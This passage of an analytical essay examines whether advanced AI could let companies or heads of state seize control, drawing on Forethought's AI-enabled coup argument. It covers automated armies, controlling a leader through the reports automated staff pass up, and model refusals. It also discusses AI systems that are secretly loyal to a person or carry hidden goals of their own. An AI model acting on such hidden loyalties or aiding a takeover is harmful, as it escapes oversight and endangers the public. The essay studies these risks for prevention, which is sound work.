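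Delay would also make action harder. Barnett classes AI companies' political influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and thinks that the influence worsens the dependence. A government that could tax a company heavily in 2027 might find in 2030 that hospitals, banks and its own agencies could not work without that company.

For a company in this race, the most valuable use of money might therefore be to delay hostile laws. Lobbyists can often do this even when they cannot get a favourable law passed, and the East India Company's allies in Parliament helped it keep its powers for decades. A company growing at 7.6% a month would be almost six times as large after a two-year delay.

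## Whether AI removes the need for human cooperation

A company that delays hostile laws gains time, but it would still need a great many people to help it control a government. People trying to buy power have always depended on others who could refuse to help. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and would obey whoever paid for them, the same amount of money would buy more political and military control.

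### The argument from replaceable people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It has four premises:

1. Rulers need people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers for force, on civil servants to carry out decisions and on workers to keep the economy going.
2. People can refuse. Their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has restrained leaders throughout history.
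3. AI workers and autonomous weapons could replace many of these people.
4. Someone could make the replacements loyal to one person or a small group.

If all four are true, a leader could seize power without winning over many supporters, and could later replace even those few.

The history of hired forces supports the first two premises. Wallenstein's officers killed him, and Kolomoisky's battalions did not fight to keep him in office. But soldiers' refusal has never been a complete check on private power. The East India Company's sepoys conquered much of India for a foreign employer that paid them on time.

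The third premise requires much more advanced technology. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 it described this as far beyond the AI of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but soldiers also do physical work. Forethought still expects military competition to drive automation, because generals who fear that a rival will automate first have a reason to hurry.

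The fourth premise is about politics as much as technology. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since lawmakers and the public would press for systems that obey the law. They worry that a head of state would push for personal obedience, that designers would leave it unclear whether the law or the leader comes first, and that fear of war would cut the debate short. People could decide each of these matters differently, so a society can refuse singularly loyal AI.

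An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution it appeared to serve. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception unsophisticated and easy to detect, but expected it to become harder to detect as AI did more of the work of building AI.

### What would happen to the conversion rate

Hadshar explained the economic side of the argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Large organisations are also hard to coordinate, and a country can't quickly produce more adults. She argues that AI has none of these limits because anyone with enough computing power can run more copies, which would make it much easier to turn money into labour.

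In the softer version of the illustrative model, ten times the money would then give ten times the control instead of 1.6, provided that AI supplied everything the model calls "loyalty". It might supply only some of it, such as obedient staff and soldiers but not legal authority or territory. Splitting loyalty's exponent of 0.8 equally between these two groups gives

control = money^0.2 × staff^0.4 × everything else^0.4

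| What money can buy at a constant price | Control with 10 times the money | Control with 100 times the money |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | about 1.6 | about 2.5 |
| Staff and soldiers only | about 4 | about 16 |
| Both groups | 10 | 100 |

If AI replaced even some human cooperation, money would become far more powerful than it has been. But under the stricter version of the model, in which control equals the scarcest input, obedient machines would not increase the buyer's control until the buyer also had all the other inputs.

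Governments could also buy loyal machines at a constant price. The US armed forces spend about four times what the hypothetical trillion-dollar company would keep each year, so if both paid the same price, the government would buy more. To gain an advantage, a private buyer would need something the government could not get, which is why Forethought treats exclusive access to the most capable AI as a separate danger from loyalty.

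### The old bottlenecks, one at a time

#### Soldiers' loyalty

Coups are so expensive because soldiers weigh a plotter's reward against the risk of prison. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove that choice, but people would still have to build, maintain and command the machines.

Armies have begun to send robots where they used to send soldiers. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators killed a five-man Russian squad with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that November attack. Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

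Human operators controlled the machines in Noone's example, but AI is taking over some of the work. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian ground robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and a crew still watched for mines and drones. A later report, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026), gives the manufacturer's account of a much longer mission. Russia has fielded V2U attack drones that identify targets without an operator, according to Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index.

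Vision of Humanity also mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At 200 each, 10,000 drones would need 50 operators. That figure leaves out mechanics, suppliers and commanders, and controlling drones is easier in a demonstration than in a war. Still, the demonstration suggests that automation could greatly reduce the number of people who could refuse to cooperate long before it replaced them all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares future US Army officers with civilians, predicts that militaries will need human commanders and operators for the foreseeable future.

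Fewer people would also mean fewer chances for someone to stop a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain, who wrongly thought war had broken out, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for this kind of disobedience.

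#### Coordination

Soldiers hesitate to join a coup because they don't know what other units will do. Automated units under one command would all act on the same order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests a plotter might need only 10% of an automated force if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

That condition matters because designers could instead make the other 90% defend the constitution. Human units would also still have to pick a side, and they might mistake a small automated force for the likely winner, much as the Ghanaian officers Naunihal Singh studied followed whichever side seemed to be winning. Part of the coordination problem would therefore move from soldiers to the people who decide how military systems behave when authorities disagree. Today's armies, which still rely on human operators and commanders, have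 not had to make that decision.

#### Administrators

Officials can delay, leak or quietly ignore an order. AI systems could process tax returns, benefit claims and police files without doing any of these things. But a government run by AI systems would still need information about the country, and a ruler might find it harder to know whether that information was right.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated administrators could take real decisions away from the ruler they serve, because they would control which reports reach the ruler and how each choice is framed. It cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts wrong. Complaints had little effect until the injustice was large enough to force a royal commission.

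Robodebt used far simpler software than today's AI, so current systems can take over some administrative work. But ministers had chosen the scheme and could have ended it, so it is better evidence that automation can hide a policy's harm than that it takes power from rulers.

#### Legal authority

A company with a million obedient AI workers would have no more right to tax or arrest people than it has now. AI could help someone find gaps in a constitution, but it can't get a court order for a person who has no legal claim. Current models can already do legal research, and this hasn't changed the authority of the courts.

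A head of state starts with a claim to control the military. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text would rule out an army of robots that follow only the president. The framers did not have such an army in mind.

Making machines obey the law would be safer, but it also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. An automated army that always enforced existing law might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a problem and replied that automating the army would settle in advance how it acts in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone had thought about it.

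#### A tax base

AI could give governments a large new source of revenue that depends on a few companies instead of millions of workers. AI would not by itself give those companies the power to tax. The effect on public budgets is limited for now because both Anthropic and OpenAI made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026.

#### Weapons and territory

The idea that an AI company could simply build its own robot army faces a strong objection. Robots need factories, chips, electricity and land to operate from. Ukraine can build them in large numbers because it is a state at war. A private company would need permits, and a government would probably notice an arms factory.

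Forethought describes two ways someone might acquire a robot army. They might use much more advanced AI to design and produce new weapons very quickly, or they might gain control of weapons that the state had already built. The first route depends on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI that builds better AI sets off very rapid progress. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a private robot army would need "a really quite big" intelligence explosion. The second route requires no factory, but the state must first automate its forces and protect them badly.

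Robots may also become cheap. Forethought quotes an estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in 2025 and could eventually cost less than $1. But price was never the only obstacle to a private army, and some of the inputs a robot army would need come from very few suppliers. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A government that controls access to these suppliers can stop a private buyer, though the same concentration helps whoever already has the chips.

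#### Public acceptance

Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The government had soldiers, but the country could not function well while so many other people refused to cooperate. Strikes work for the same reason. If machines did most of the work, a ruler could ignore a strike, and if they also did the policing, a ruler could put down an uprising without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours.

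No current AI system comes close to running an economy without people. Amazon alone needs about 1.5 million workers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article on how AI could shift power to a few people. Before AI can replace workers, it may help persuade people to accept someone's rule. Davidson recalled two studies in which AI was nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans. But people can be persuaded on one question and still distrust whoever owns the AI, and AI could also help them check what they hear.

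### Refusals, rivals and governments that move first

A government already has an army, so it can automate its forces before any company builds an army of its own. This makes a private takeover less likely, but it doesn't protect a country from its own leader. Autocrats have a particular reason to automate. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, points out that autonomous systems would reduce a regime's dependence on soldiers who might turn against it.

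Few shared rules restrain military AI. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, objected that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar agreed, but found this worrying because an army that has automated slowly for years may have little practice in checking AI systems when a crisis suddenly speeds up automation. The United States, for example, built the atomic bomb in four or five years because it feared that Germany would build one first.

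#### Would the models refuse?

AI systems could be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders if their developers trained them to refuse, as Forethought recommends. Current models can refuse requests, and the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude have already frustrated some government users. But someone with enough control over training could remove these limits.

Copies of an AI model would also be more likely than human soldiers to all obey or all refuse an order. Suppose 1,000 soldiers receive an illegal order, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. About 100 will refuse, and at least one almost certainly will. If the order goes instead to 1,000 identical copies of a model that has the same 10% chance, and they all respond alike, there is a 10% chance that all of them refuse and a 90% chance that none does. This example exaggerates the contrast, since soldiers influence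 each other and copies can respond differently to different circumstances. An army might still want models from several developers, because their failures would be less likely to coincide.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Filan argued that a company able to give an AI a secret loyalty should fear that the AI already has hidden goals of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of losing control to it would be a bad risk for an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and might already be willing to sell the system despite some risk. The danger would still deter anyone who takes it seriously, but it is less likely to deter someone who is reckless or trusts the tests too much.

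#### Does it help to have several AI companies?

A company with several equal rivals could not count on having better AI than everyone trying to stop it. Rivals could also inspect each other's models for hidden loyalties. Davidson suggests that one company's AI might operate a military robot while another's could shut the robot down. He thinks even two independent developers would provide much of the benefit of having several.

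The market for language models is competitive but has few major suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The three could still limit one another's power, unless they shared an interest in not doing so.

Competition among AI companies offers much less protection against a head of state, who could buy from all of them. Hadshar points out that a president could make military AI personally loyal even if every supplier had similar systems. To prevent this, the companies would have to refuse together, because a supplier that refused alone might only lose the contract to another, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon.

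### Concentration without a seizure

Hadshar thinks power could also concentrate gradually, without a coup. In her scenario for the United States, elections continue and nobody loses the vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Most people no longer have jobs, so candidates compete over the size of state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few owners decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

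The mechanism resembles the *resource curse*, the tendency of some governments that rely on oil or diamond revenue to neglect or exploit their people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Workers would also lose the ability to strike, one of the few kinds of power that doesn't depend on a government's goodwill.

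Norway is the obvious counterexample, as a rich oil producer with a strong democracy. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. Hadshar offers another, based on rough figures for how much of each government's revenue comes from oil:

| Country or region | Share of revenue from oil |
|---|---|
| Norway | about 30% |
| Gulf states | about 70% |
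| Equatorial Guinea | about 90% |

If the share is what matters, even Norway's institutions might not survive an economy in which nearly all revenue came from AI. But three examples aren't enough to show which of the two explanations is right. The causation may also run the other way, because a government that neglects its people may never develop other industries to tax.

Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people keep their vote although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that values matter too, and she expects governments to redistribute some of the gains. But she doubts that values alone would protect people for generations once their rulers no longer needed them. Her argument is plausible over decades, but some workers could gain bargaining power at first. She accepts that AI may replace office work before manual work, which would make manual workers more valuable for a while.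 They could use that period to demand better safeguards.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so arguments like Hadshar's must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Hadshar's answer is that change may be too fast for institutions, and that people may not understand what is happening. War, unemployment and disputes over whether AI deserves rights could all distract them. Those who do notice might accept a share of the wealth in exchange for keeping quiet.

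Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most of today's rich and powerful. 80,000 Hours counts this among the reasons for optimism. But the Russian oligarchs also had a common interest in limiting the ruler's power and failed to act on it, so such an interest is not a reliable safeguard. Voters in a democracy are better placed, since they can remove a government without first agreeing on a revolt.

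### Company heads and heads of state

If AI does weaken the need for human cooperation, the head of a leading AI company and the head of a state that uses its systems are the most likely to benefit, but not everyone with money will.

| | Head of an AI company | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | Usually gets it first | Has to buy it, demand it or build it |
| Armed force | None | Already commands the military |
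| Legal claim to obedience | Over employees, within their contracts | Over soldiers and officials, within the law |
| Need to hide personal loyalty | Very high | Low, if the public or courts accept it |
| People who could object | Employees, directors, investors and the government | Soldiers, officials, judges, legislators and voters |

The company head's great advantage is access to the company's best models, which companies use internally before they sell them. An executive might demand unrestricted use. If AI also replaced the company's researchers, fewer employees would know what the executive was doing. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders have always relied on boards and senior executives, just as heads of state have relied on generals and intelligence chiefs; AI could weaken both groups.

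Davidson compares AI companies with arms manufacturers, which make fighter planes but don't stage coups. Their weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and a plot would require several manufacturers to work together. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and an AI company that dominated the market might not need the help of other companies.

The company head would still have to hide the plan from auditors, employees and the armed forces for years. A modern military also uses hundreds of different systems from many contractors, so control of one general-purpose model would not automatically give control of the weapons. Davidson describes this as a technical problem that might be impossible to solve. If the government discovered the plan, it could also use its existing army against the company.

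A head of state could do much of it openly, by arguing that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do. Davidson expects the danger to be greatest in countries such as Russia and China, whose leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power. He puts the probability of a coup that uses AI in the United States at roughly 10%, but calls the number "very made up". He reaches it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%. He adds that the true figure might be higher, because either a company or a president could carry out a coup. These numbers are best read as a sign that he takes the risk seriously.

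This comparison mostly counts against private wealth as a route to control. AI would make money most useful to someone who already had the other things that control requires, and a head of state has more of them than a company head. A company head could try to gain by supplying the ruler. But once the ruler had loyal systems that worked without the company, the ruler would have little need for the company head, much as the East India Company had little need for the Jagat Seths after it took control of Bengal's revenue. The company head would gain in the end only if the ruler kept needing the next model and could not get it elsewhere, or if the company secretly controlled the systems the ruler relied on.
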